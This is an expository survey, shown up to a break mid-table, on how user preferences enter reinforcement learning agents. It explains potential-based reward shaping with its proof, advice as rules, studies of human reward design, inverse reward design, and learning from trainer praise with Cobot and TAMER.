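# Methods for incorporating user preferences into reinforcement learning agents

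## What a user's preference is to a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, the reward. Agents trained this way have played games, controlled robots and, more recently, carried out long tasks with a language model choosing the steps. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward. The people who live or work with the agent usually care about other things too, such as which rooms it enters, how it moves and what it does with their data. Incorporating a user's preferences means including such wishes in the material the agent learns from.

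The user is seldom the engineer who built the agent, and often starts using it after most of its training is over. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical household robot that comes with general skills but must learn where its new owners want things put away and which habits they dislike. The manufacturer could not have programmed these preferences in advance.

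### States, rewards and policies

The standard model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has five parts: a set of states $S$; a set of actions $A$; a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$; a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which assigns a number to that step; and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

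A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions: the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions, with a reward $r_t$ at each step. The return is the discounted sum of those rewards:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now, and with $\gamma = 1$ timing makes no difference. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from every state. If two policies differ only in whether they respect the user's wish, and the reward function doesn't reflect that difference, they have the same return, so the agent's objective doesn't favor the one the user would prefer.

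### A ladder and a storage area

*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) uses a small example to test a system for teaching agents new concepts. The agent moves about a grid in a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft and must drop a ladder at a marked target. It starts without a ladder. It can pick up planks and craft one at a crafting station, or it can enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it at the same station. The user wants the ladder delivered without the agent entering the storage area.

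Suppose the planks route takes 20 steps and the storage route takes 16, including two inside the area, one to enter and one to pick up the ladder. For simplicity, $\gamma = 1$. The step counts are illustrative, but the rewards below come from Soni and colleagues, except for the penalty of 1.

| Reward function | Return, planks route | Return, storage route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for delivery, −0.0045 per step | 0.910 | 0.928 | Storage |
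| As above, and +2 for picking up the broken ladder | 0.910 | 2.928 | Storage |
| As above, and −1 for each step in the storage area | 0.910 | 0.928 | Storage |
| The same, but with −2 for each step in the storage area | 0.910 | −1.072 | Planks |

In the first row, the agent goes through the storage area to save four steps, a gain of 0.018. Soni and colleagues added the bonus of 2 so that an agent with no information about the user's wish would reliably go against it. In the third row, the user sets a penalty as large as the whole value of the delivery and the agent's behaviour does not change, yet doubling that penalty changes the best policy completely. To find out why the smaller penalty has no effect, the user would have to know about the bonus and count the steps the agent spends in the storage area.

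### The task and the way of doing it

The delivery is the task, and staying out of the storage area is a preference about how the agent does it. Researchers had already made this distinction in automated planning, an older field in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In *Planning with Preferences using Logic Programming*, Son and Pontelli write that a plan must reach the goal but may or may not satisfy the preference. Their example is a traveller who has to get to the airport and would rather take a taxi than drive. If there is no taxi, the traveller drives, whereas a planner that treated the taxi as part of the goal would find no plan.

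A reward function can blur this distinction without anyone noticing. Suppose the ladder map has no planks and an episode ends after 100 steps. With the penalty of 2, fetching and delivering the broken ladder earns −1.072, while standing still loses only 0.45 in step costs, so the best policy is to do nothing. That is correct if by "avoid the storage area" the user meant "never go in there, even if the ladder stays where it is". But the user could also have meant "use the planks when there are planks". In that case, the penalty has to lie between about 1.01 and 1.69 per step, which is large enough to make the agent choose planks when it can and small enough that delivering the ladder still beats standing still when it can't.

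Preferences also differ in what they are about. Son and Pontelli separate preferences about states (be where some property holds), about actions (use this one when possible) and about whole trajectories, and they let a user rank several preferences. Similar wordings can express different preferences. An agent that starts an episode inside the storage area violates "do not be in the storage area", which concerns a state, but not "do not walk into the storage area", which concerns an action. Preferences about whole trajectories are harder to express in an MDP, because its reward function scores one step at a time. Rewarding an agent for visiting the garden once before it delivers the ladder, for example, requires a state that records whether the visit has happened.

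The same task can thus have a different best policy for each user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, give the example of a request to "plan a one-day trip in Tokyo", where one user wants museums and another wants anime. They train language-model agents on two separate rewards, one for the general quality of the work and one for its fit with the user, and combine the two with weights. They also argue that a policy with access to the user's profile can never do worse on average than one without it. This is plausible, since a policy can always ignore the profile. A single policy for everyone has to compromise wherever users disagree. Their disagreement may affect only a small part of the agent's behaviour. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) describes phone agents that pursue the same goal for two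 kinds of user, one who puts usefulness first and one who puts privacy first. The two trajectories share their opening steps and diverge where privacy is at stake.

### Four ways to convey the wish

The owner of the ladder agent could edit the reward, as in the table, by subtracting some amount for every step the agent takes in the storage area. Or they could watch the agent work and press a button marked "bad" whenever it heads for the area. The agent would then learn to predict the owner's judgments and choose actions they would approve of.

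The user could instead compare two short recordings of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A function trained on many such choices scores behaviour much as the user would. The user could also say "avoid the storage area", which works if the agent can detect when it is there.

### Why the user cannot point to a variable

That condition is hard to meet when the user cannot read the agent's state representation, such as an image, which is the case Soni and colleagues assume. If the state were a short list of named variables, such as row, column and "has ladder", a programmer could write the penalty in one line. Their images of the grid are 56 pixels wide and 56 high with three colour values for each pixel, or 9,408 numbers in total. No single number indicates whether the agent is in the storage area. That information is in a pattern across many of them, the agent's figure against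 the floor of the area, and the pattern shifts as the agent moves.

Many agents do not work directly from the pixels either. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a neural network can compress each observation into a much shorter vector, and the agent then learns to predict how its actions will change that vector. *From Pixels to Factors* (Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris, 2025) explains why the entries of this vector are not guaranteed to be the familiar variables. If the true state is the agent's position $(x, y)$, the network might output $(x+y)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(y-x)/\sqrt{2}$, which is the same position after a rotation by 45 degrees. Neither number is the row or the column, but the pair contains the same information as $(x, y)$ and predicts the future equally well, so training for prediction gives no reason to favour one over the other.

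Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues recover separate variables from pixels in three small test worlds by comparing what follows each action with what follows when the agent does nothing. Even in theory, the recovered variables may be reordered and reversibly distorted versions of the true ones, so a person must still work out which is which. The theory also covers only variables that the agent's actions can influence independently. Being in the storage area is a relation between the agent's position and a region of the map, so a user would have to build it from the recovered variables.

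Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, see little reason to expect the abstractions a learning system forms for its own use to match human ones. If they don't match, people must study the machine's internal representation, exchange raw images and videos with it, or have engineers add a layer of human words on top. They argue for the added layer because the other two options put the burden on the human. The agent can keep using its own representation underneath.

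Each word in such a layer needs a grounding, a link from the name to the agent's data, usually a classifier that takes a state and returns true or false. Even a simple word can need different groundings in different environments. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "left of" in three Atari video games. In Kangaroo, the player counts as left of a ladder only if both are on the same platform. In Seaquest, the player can be left of a diver at any height. In Skiing, the player's position is compared with the midpoint between two flags. Programmers have usually written such definitions by hand for each game, which requires another program to first turn the picture into a list of objects with coordinates.

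### Wishes that people can and cannot put into words

A user's preference is explicit if they can state it in words or symbols, like "avoid the storage area", and tacit if they can recognise or demonstrate it but cannot spell it out. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) illustrates tacit preferences with a simulated humanoid from a standard set of control benchmarks. The humanoid's built-in reward is a carefully weighted sum of explicit quantities such as speed and control force, but an agent trained on it learns to run at the right speed in an unnatural way. Most people can tell at a glance that the gait is wrong, but very few could write the formula for a human-like walk.

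People therefore convey tacit wishes by showing or judging behaviour, usually with clips. Clips can also convey explicit wishes, but Kambhampati and colleagues call them "wildly cumbersome" for that purpose. The answer to "which of these two is better?" holds at most one bit of information, and it is ambiguous. A clip of the planks route and a clip of the storage route differ in length, in what the agent carries and in where it walks, and the choice alone does not show which difference the user minded. Soni and colleagues add that someone who rates or compares behaviour has to give feedback on the whole task, even when they only want to convey one objection.

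Many preferences fall between the two kinds. Guan and colleagues give the example of a household robot that should walk more softly and take smaller steps at night, while people are asleep. Its owner cannot define softness of movement, but can name it and say whether the robot should move more or less softly.

A person can state a preference explicitly without the agent being able to act on it, because that depends on the agent's groundings. The owner of the ladder agent can express their wish perfectly well, but an agent with no grounding for "storage area" cannot interpret it.

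### What to ask of a method

Four questions let us compare methods as different as a penalty and a set of choices between clips. One is what the user supplies, which may be numbers, button presses, choices between clips, words, or labels on pictures. Metz and colleagues describe a tension here, because people do best with expressive forms of feedback but learning algorithms need input that translates into a model update.

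Methods also differ in what the system stores once the user has finished. Editing the reward produces a changed formula. Scolding the agent produces a learned prediction of the user's approval, and judging clips of its behaviour produces a reward model, a network that maps behaviour to a score. Telling the agent to avoid the storage area produces a classifier that recognises the area and a record that the agent should stay out of it.

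How the stored item changes the policy also matters. The agent usually retrains on an altered reward, but it can also pick, at each step, the action it expects the user to rate highest. The details determine whether the agent still does its task, which the agent on the map without planks failed to do when it stood still.

Preference models also differ in how easily later users can inspect or reuse them. Guan and colleagues point out that the internals of a neural reward model are generally unreadable, and that it is unclear how a model trained for one person could serve others with different goals. Soni and colleagues' system keeps each concept it learns, so later users benefit from the first user's labelling. For example, someone who wants the agent to tidy the storage area can use the same classifier as the ladder's owner, even though their wishes are opposite.

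## Writing preferences into the reward: shaping and early advice (1990s to 2000s)

The most direct way to influence what an agent learns is to edit its reward by hand. In the 1990s, researchers mostly did this to speed up learning. An agent that earns reward only at a distant goal has to reach the goal by accident before it can learn anything, so they added smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. A user's preference can be added to the reward in the same way. The theory of shaping distinguishes additions that only help the agent learn from those that change what it ends up doing.

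### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Their first reward function rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not penalise it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the rest.

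Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate the failure with four positions in a row with a goal at the end. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. An agent that moves back and forth then gains 1 on every round trip and has no reason ever to finish. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar trap for a football-playing robot, where a bonus for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

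### Rewards that cannot change the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential as extra reward at each step:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still gains 3, but a step back now loses 3. The round trip has a total reward of −2, the same as without shaping.

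The theorem is that every optimal policy for the shaped reward $R+F$ is also optimal for the original reward $R$, and vice versa. The proof takes a few lines. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the highest expected return open to an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, by which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards, averaged over the possible next states:

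$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\right]$$

Now write $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ for $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The equation becomes

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\right]$$

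which is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem. The optimal values there are therefore the old ones minus $\Phi(s)$. Within any one state this lowers every action's value by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same relation holds for the values of any policy, not only the optimal one, so a nearly optimal policy for the shaped reward is nearly optimal for the original too.

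Adding up the shaping rewards along a trajectory gives the same result. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot change where it started, so $\Phi(s_0)$ does not affect its choices. The other term vanishes in a discounted task that never ends. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that in a task that ends, this term remains unless the designer sets the final state's potential to zero. For $\gamma = 1$, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

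Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities and an original reward for which it leads the agent to a worse policy. A designer who does not know the environment can therefore guarantee that an added reward is harmless only if it is potential-based. In a particular environment, many other additions do no harm. The penalty of 1 per step in the ladder example was not potential-based, but the agent still took the same route. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem by describing every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

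### Choosing a potential

Any potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but some don't help the agent learn. Ng and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the highest expected return from state $s$. If the estimate were perfect, the best action in each state would have an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action a negative one, so the agent could choose well by looking one step ahead.

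Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, with distance counted in horizontal and vertical steps. They also tried half that potential. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential there assumed that the five stages took about equally long, so on a grid that takes 50 steps to cross, it was −25 once the agent had two flags. They compared this with a more finely tuned estimate. They call the resulting reductions in learning time "substantial".

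Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what such a potential does inside a learning algorithm. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of estimated values $Q(s,a)$. After each step it moves the relevant entry by a fraction of the error

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but whose table starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every entry for state $s$. The term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ enters the first learner's error through the reward and the second's through the table, so the two errors are equal. Given the same experiences, the two tables always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not affect any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values, as nearly all commonly used rules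 do.

A potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, which the agent gradually replaces with what it learns from experience. A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when the initial values are too low, an agent can take a number of steps exponential in the size of the problem to first reach the goal.

### Why the storage area needs a real penalty

The guarantee is a problem for a user with a preference. Suppose the owner of the ladder agent tries to keep it out of the storage area with a potential of −2 for every state inside and 0 for every state outside, again with $\gamma = 1$. The table compares this potential with the penalty of 2 for each step in the area.

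| Step on the storage route | Reward from the potential | Reward from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the area | −2 | −2 |
| Pick up the broken ladder | 0 | −2 |
| Leave the area | +2 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | −4 |

The agent gets its 2 back at the door, so the storage route has the same return as before and is still the best policy. A larger potential would not help, because the agent would lose more on the way in and regain more on the way out. Discounting doesn't change the outcome either. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the three rewards are −1.8, +0.2 and +2, and their discounted sum from the moment of entry is −1.8 + 0.18 + 1.62, which is again zero. If the storage and planks routes had been equally good to begin with, a potential would not break the tie.

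Early in training, the owner might think the method had worked, because the potential makes the storage area look bad and the agent may well avoid it for a while. The agent then learns that the shorter route through the storage area is worth more, and starts taking it.

A preference that should change the best route therefore requires changing the reward itself. The penalty per step does this, and so does the penalty that Soni and colleagues' system applies once it has learned to recognise a concept. Because these penalties are meant to change the best policy, the guarantee that it stays the same no longer holds, and the designer has to check by other means that the agent still delivers the ladder. Once the penalty is part of the reward, a good potential can still help the agent find the planks route sooner.

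### The same effect on a running robot

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim et al., 2023) compared the two kinds of addition on a simulated humanoid learning to run. The basic reward favoured following commanded speeds and penalised jerky or strenuous movement. Agents trained on this alone tended to run with their legs turned inward. The researchers then added three common terms that rewarded an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned leg joints. One group of agents received these terms directly at every step. Another group received only the change in each term from one step to the next, with the terms serving as potentials.

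The direct terms affected the agents' behaviour more. Agents trained with them ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.60, while those trained with potentials ran at 0.639. An engineer who wanted the robot to run at 0.60 metres would therefore need the direct terms, though either version would do if the height term were only there to help the robot stay upright.

Unlike most earlier studies, Jeon and colleagues found that potentials sped up learning only marginally. The main benefit of potentials was that they made the reward easier to tune. When the researchers varied the weight of each term from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it, agents with potentials changed far less than agents given the terms directly. At high weights the direct terms dominated, especially the one for an upright torso, because a running body naturally leans and sways.

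The potentials also corrected the inward-turned legs, but this is probably not a counterexample to the theorem. The odd gait made the robot more stable early in training but hindered it in fast turns, so the agents had most likely settled on a poor policy, and the potentials helped them find a better one. The experiment also did not strictly meet the theorem's conditions. Training was unstable with the discount factor in the shaping term, so the researchers set it to 1 there while the agent still discounted at 0.99. As a result, the potentials did not cancel completely, and the remainder was equivalent to a direct reward with $1-\gamma$, or one hundredth, of the weight.

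### Advice as rules

A preference like "use the planks if you can see any" is awkward to express in numbers. Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, let an observer watch the agent and occasionally make suggestions in a simple programming language with if-then rules and loops. A neural network estimated how useful each action was, and their system turned each rule into part of that network. When a rule's conditions held, the added part raised the estimate for the action the rule recommended. Reinforcement learning then continued, adjusting the new connections along with the old ones.

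This is much closer to how people express explicit preferences, and the observer needs no knowledge of the reward function. The rule's terms must still correspond to something in the network's input, so the grounding problem remains. Maclin and Shavlik (1996), in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, report that good advice raised the agent's expected reward whenever it was given during training, and that further advice raised it again. But they measured only the reward the agent earned, so their results don't show whether it kept following the advice. If a rule conflicts with the reward, later training will probably override it, much as experience overwrites a potential.

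Behboudian and colleagues specified that an ideal method of this kind should accept any advice, speed up learning when the advice is good, and leave the optimal policy unchanged. A method that Harutyunyan and colleagues published in 2015 seemed to meet all three requirements by learning a potential from the advice during training, but Behboudian and colleagues found an error in the proof. The potential keeps changing and biases the agent's values by its current amount, but the proof had corrected only for the initial amount. They confirmed the flaw on a four-square grid, where an agent whose adviser rewarded moves away from the goal never settled on the best route. Correcting the formula fixed this, but the agent then learned more slowly than one without advice, even when the advice was good.

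Their solution keeps the advice separate from the reward. The agent learns one set of values from the reward and another from the advice, and chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two. The weight on the advice starts at 1 and falls to zero over a fixed number of episodes. On a 20-by-20 grid and in balancing a pole on a moving cart, agents with good advice learned faster than agents without it. In the four-square test, the best results came from fading out bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, so it helps to know how good the advice is before setting the schedule.

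These methods suit an adviser who wants to help with the task, but not the ladder's owner, whose wish would no longer affect the agent's behavior by the end of training.

Later researchers have let the shaping change during training. In Laud and DeJong's *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (2002), the extra rewards for a simulated walker depend on what it has experienced so far. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of such methods. The framework separates rewards that supplement the task's own reward from rewards that replace it. This distinction is useful because the classical guarantee covers only supplements, and in its original form only those with a fixed potential. Researchers do not yet know how fast the shaping can change before it destabilises the learner.

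### How well people write rewards

Writing a preference into the reward means choosing numbers for it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, do this for a very small task. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should spend as many of its 200 time steps as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

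Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy was not the one they wanted. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners but failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty (which they judged best), 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty (fairly good), and −1 to being both hungry and thirsty (worst). The optimal policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, because every step there earns 0.3, whereas an agent that leaves for the food risks becoming thirsty on the way.

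The participants had studied the field, yet they made the same mistake as in the bicycle example. Booth and colleagues trace it to the way 83% of them rated each state by how good it is in itself. The agent, however, maximises the sum of these ratings over time, so a mildly good state that it can stay in may outweigh an excellent one that takes effort to reach. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. People who train agents with praise and criticism tend to be similarly short-sighted.

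The experts also tuned their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Among the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier discarded a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate test on 5,196 reward functions, changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 left a correlation of only 0.07 between the old and new rankings. A penalty tuned until the agent behaves may therefore stop working when a developer updates the training software.

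The study covers a single toy task, and its participants had only an hour. Still, the task had four numbers to set and a clear measure of success. A household user would lack the training and would usually have a more complex agent.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

If people often write rewards that do not match what they want, an agent might do better not to take those rewards literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note that designers write a reward with certain situations in mind. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works on test maps of dirt and grass, but a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through lava, which she never considered.

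Inverse reward design treats the written reward as a clue to the true one. The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by the true standard, in the environment she was thinking of. Let the true reward of a trajectory be a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, with weights $w^*$. Let $\tilde{w}$ be the weights the designer wrote, and $\tilde{\phi}$ the average feature counts that an agent following $\tilde{w}$ produces in the training environment. Then

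$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

where $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. From this the agent uses Bayes' rule to work backwards to a probability distribution over the true weights. The exact calculation would mean solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so the researchers approximate it. In one version the agent solves the training environment with the written reward and treats the resulting behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it.

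Alice's training maps have no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde{\phi}$ is zero. Every weight on lava therefore fits her reward equally well, and the agent remains unsure whether lava is good, bad or neutral. To plan cautiously, it samples plausible rewards and picks the path that does best when each step is scored by the least favourable of them. Some of the sampled rewards make lava terrible, so the agent goes around it.

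In simulated grid worlds, these agents entered lava less often than agents that took the written reward literally, even when no feature stood for lava and the agent received only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of agent did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal agents did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as target. For the other agents, the inference became harder because they had to find a reward that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels while also working out how uncertain that reward was. No people took part in these tests, as the researchers generated the flawed rewards themselves. Booth and colleagues found rewards that worked in some layouts but not in others, which lends the basic assumption some support.

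Inverse reward design could help the ladder agent recognise that a penalty is ambiguous. Suppose the owner sets a penalty of 2 per step in the storage area after trying it on the map with planks. Any penalty above about 1.01 produces the same behaviour on that map, so the agent should treat 1.5 as roughly as plausible as 2. On the map without planks, the agent should fetch the broken ladder if the penalty is 1.5 and stand still if it is 2. An agent that takes the owner's penalty literally stands still without accounting for the other possibility. An agent using inverse reward design at least has a distribution that covers both penalties.

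How the agent should use that distribution is less clear. Cautious planning steers it away from everything unfamiliar, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. The method also needs its set of candidate rewards to include something close to the true one. They doubt that it would if, for instance, the features were the raw colour values of the terrain. They expect the agent will have to use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer next.

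## Learning from a trainer's praise and criticism (2000s to 2010s)

A user can train an agent without writing a reward function by telling it when it has just done well or badly. Researchers call this evaluative feedback. The trainer presses one key for "good" and another for "bad", and the program turns the presses into positive and negative numbers. The first systems replaced the coded reward with these numbers and left the learning algorithm unchanged.

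### Praise as ordinary reward

In 2000, a program called Cobot began learning from users' praise and criticism in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where users chat in shared rooms. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe the program in *Cobot*. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as raising a topic, introducing two users, or starting a "roll call", a local word game. Any user could reward or punish it with a typed command, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal. Users had different tastes, so Cobot learned a separate policy for each of them and combined the policies of the users in the room.

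Over five months, 254 users rewarded or punished 3,171 of Cobot's 63,123 actions. Most of them gave too little feedback for Cobot to learn any clear preference. The most active, "User M", responded to 594 actions, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls 99% of the time for this user. Yet the average reward fell over time, which would normally mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues explain that users got bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users stopped responding. Cobot's two most dedicated trainers gave less feedback as its behaviour came to match their tastes.

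Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen. The robot used Q-learning, and trainers could send it any reward from −1 to 1, optionally by clicking on an object. All but one succeeded. Q-learning applies a reward to what has just happened, but 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint about what to pick up next. About 70% of all rewards were positive, and most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the robot to take guidance as well as feedback. In a second user study, the modified robot learned significantly better on several measures.

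When a trainer praises often, an agent that maximises the sum of its rewards can get stuck in a loop, as the bicycle agent did. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports that earlier researchers often saw such loops when they treated feedback as reward. To prevent them, trainers would have to plan their signals as carefully as an engineer plans a reward function.

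### TAMER: predicting the trainer's signal

With *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), Knox and Stone (2008) switched from adding up the trainer's signal as a reward to treating it as a label on a recent action. Their agent learns a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ that predicts the signal the trainer would give for action $a$ in state $s$.

In its simplest form, the agent describes each state and action by a list of numbers $f(s,a)$, called features, and predicts the signal as a weighted sum, $\hat{H}(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a)$. When a signal $h$ arrives, the agent compares it with the prediction and corrects the weights by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

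$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat{H}(s,a)\big)\,f(s,a)$$

If the trainer gives no signal, the agent leaves its predictions unchanged, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left satisfied. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, with no random exploration in this version. If the trainer keeps criticising an action, the prediction for that action eventually falls below the prediction for another, and the agent tries the other action.

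An ordinary reinforcement learner would add up the predicted signals over the future. Knox and Stone's agent considers only the next signal, because they assume the trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who presses "bad" as the ladder agent turns towards the storage area is objecting to where the turn leads, so the signal already includes the consequences. Considering only the next signal also removes the incentive to go in circles for praise. But a trainer who rates each step without thinking ahead will mislead the agent, because the algorithm doesn't correct for this.

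People also take time to react, and a fast-moving agent may have taken several more actions before the key press arrives. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore divide each signal among recent time steps. They start from a probability density $p(x)$ for the trainer's delay of $x$ seconds. A time step that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it gets the credit

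$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx$$

which is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. In one of their tasks, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and they assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If the press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The agent averages the features of these steps using the credits as weights, and makes one correction for the average.

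### What people taught with it

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, where each action places a falling piece and the trainer has time to judge every placement. Four of them had no background in computer science. After two practice runs, the nine trainers' agents cleared an average of 65.9 lines per game by the third game. An earlier reinforcement learner had needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. The best of the other methods, a genetic algorithm, reached 586,103 lines per game, but it took 3,000 games and learned nothing in the first 500. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve further. Knox and Stone suspect that their simple learning method limited how well the agents could play.

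The second task was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top. Nineteen people trained agents for 20 episodes at a time. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, one tuned to do well over 3 episodes and the other over 20. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the 3-episode version throughout. They did better than the 20-episode version for the first five episodes and about as well after that. Agents with the five worst trainers ended up somewhat behind the 20-episode version.

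These experiments measured how well people could teach a task. Knox and Stone told the trainers to aim for the game's own score, so the results provide little evidence about preferences that differ between users.

Both tasks also relied on hand-designed features. In 2018 Warnell and colleagues introduced Deep TAMER, which uses a neural network to predict the trainer's signal from pixels. Feedback alone is too sparse to train such a network easily, so Warnell's team first trained a network to compress and reconstruct game images, and stored past feedback so that the agent could learn from it repeatedly (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*). In the Atari game Bowling, the agents came to play better than their trainers.

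### Feedback depends on what the agent usually does

TAMER predicts the trainer's feedback from only the state and the action. Knox and Stone expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a learning method that keeps adjusting to new feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues directly tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the agent usually behaves.

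Researchers recruited people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing some green squares. "Bad" dogs walked straight through the green, "alright" dogs avoided it by a needlessly long route, and "good" dogs took the shortest permitted route. Each participant watched one kind of behaviour for two episodes. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, and the researchers compared the three groups' ratings of the first step of the third episode.

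| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same step |
|---|---|
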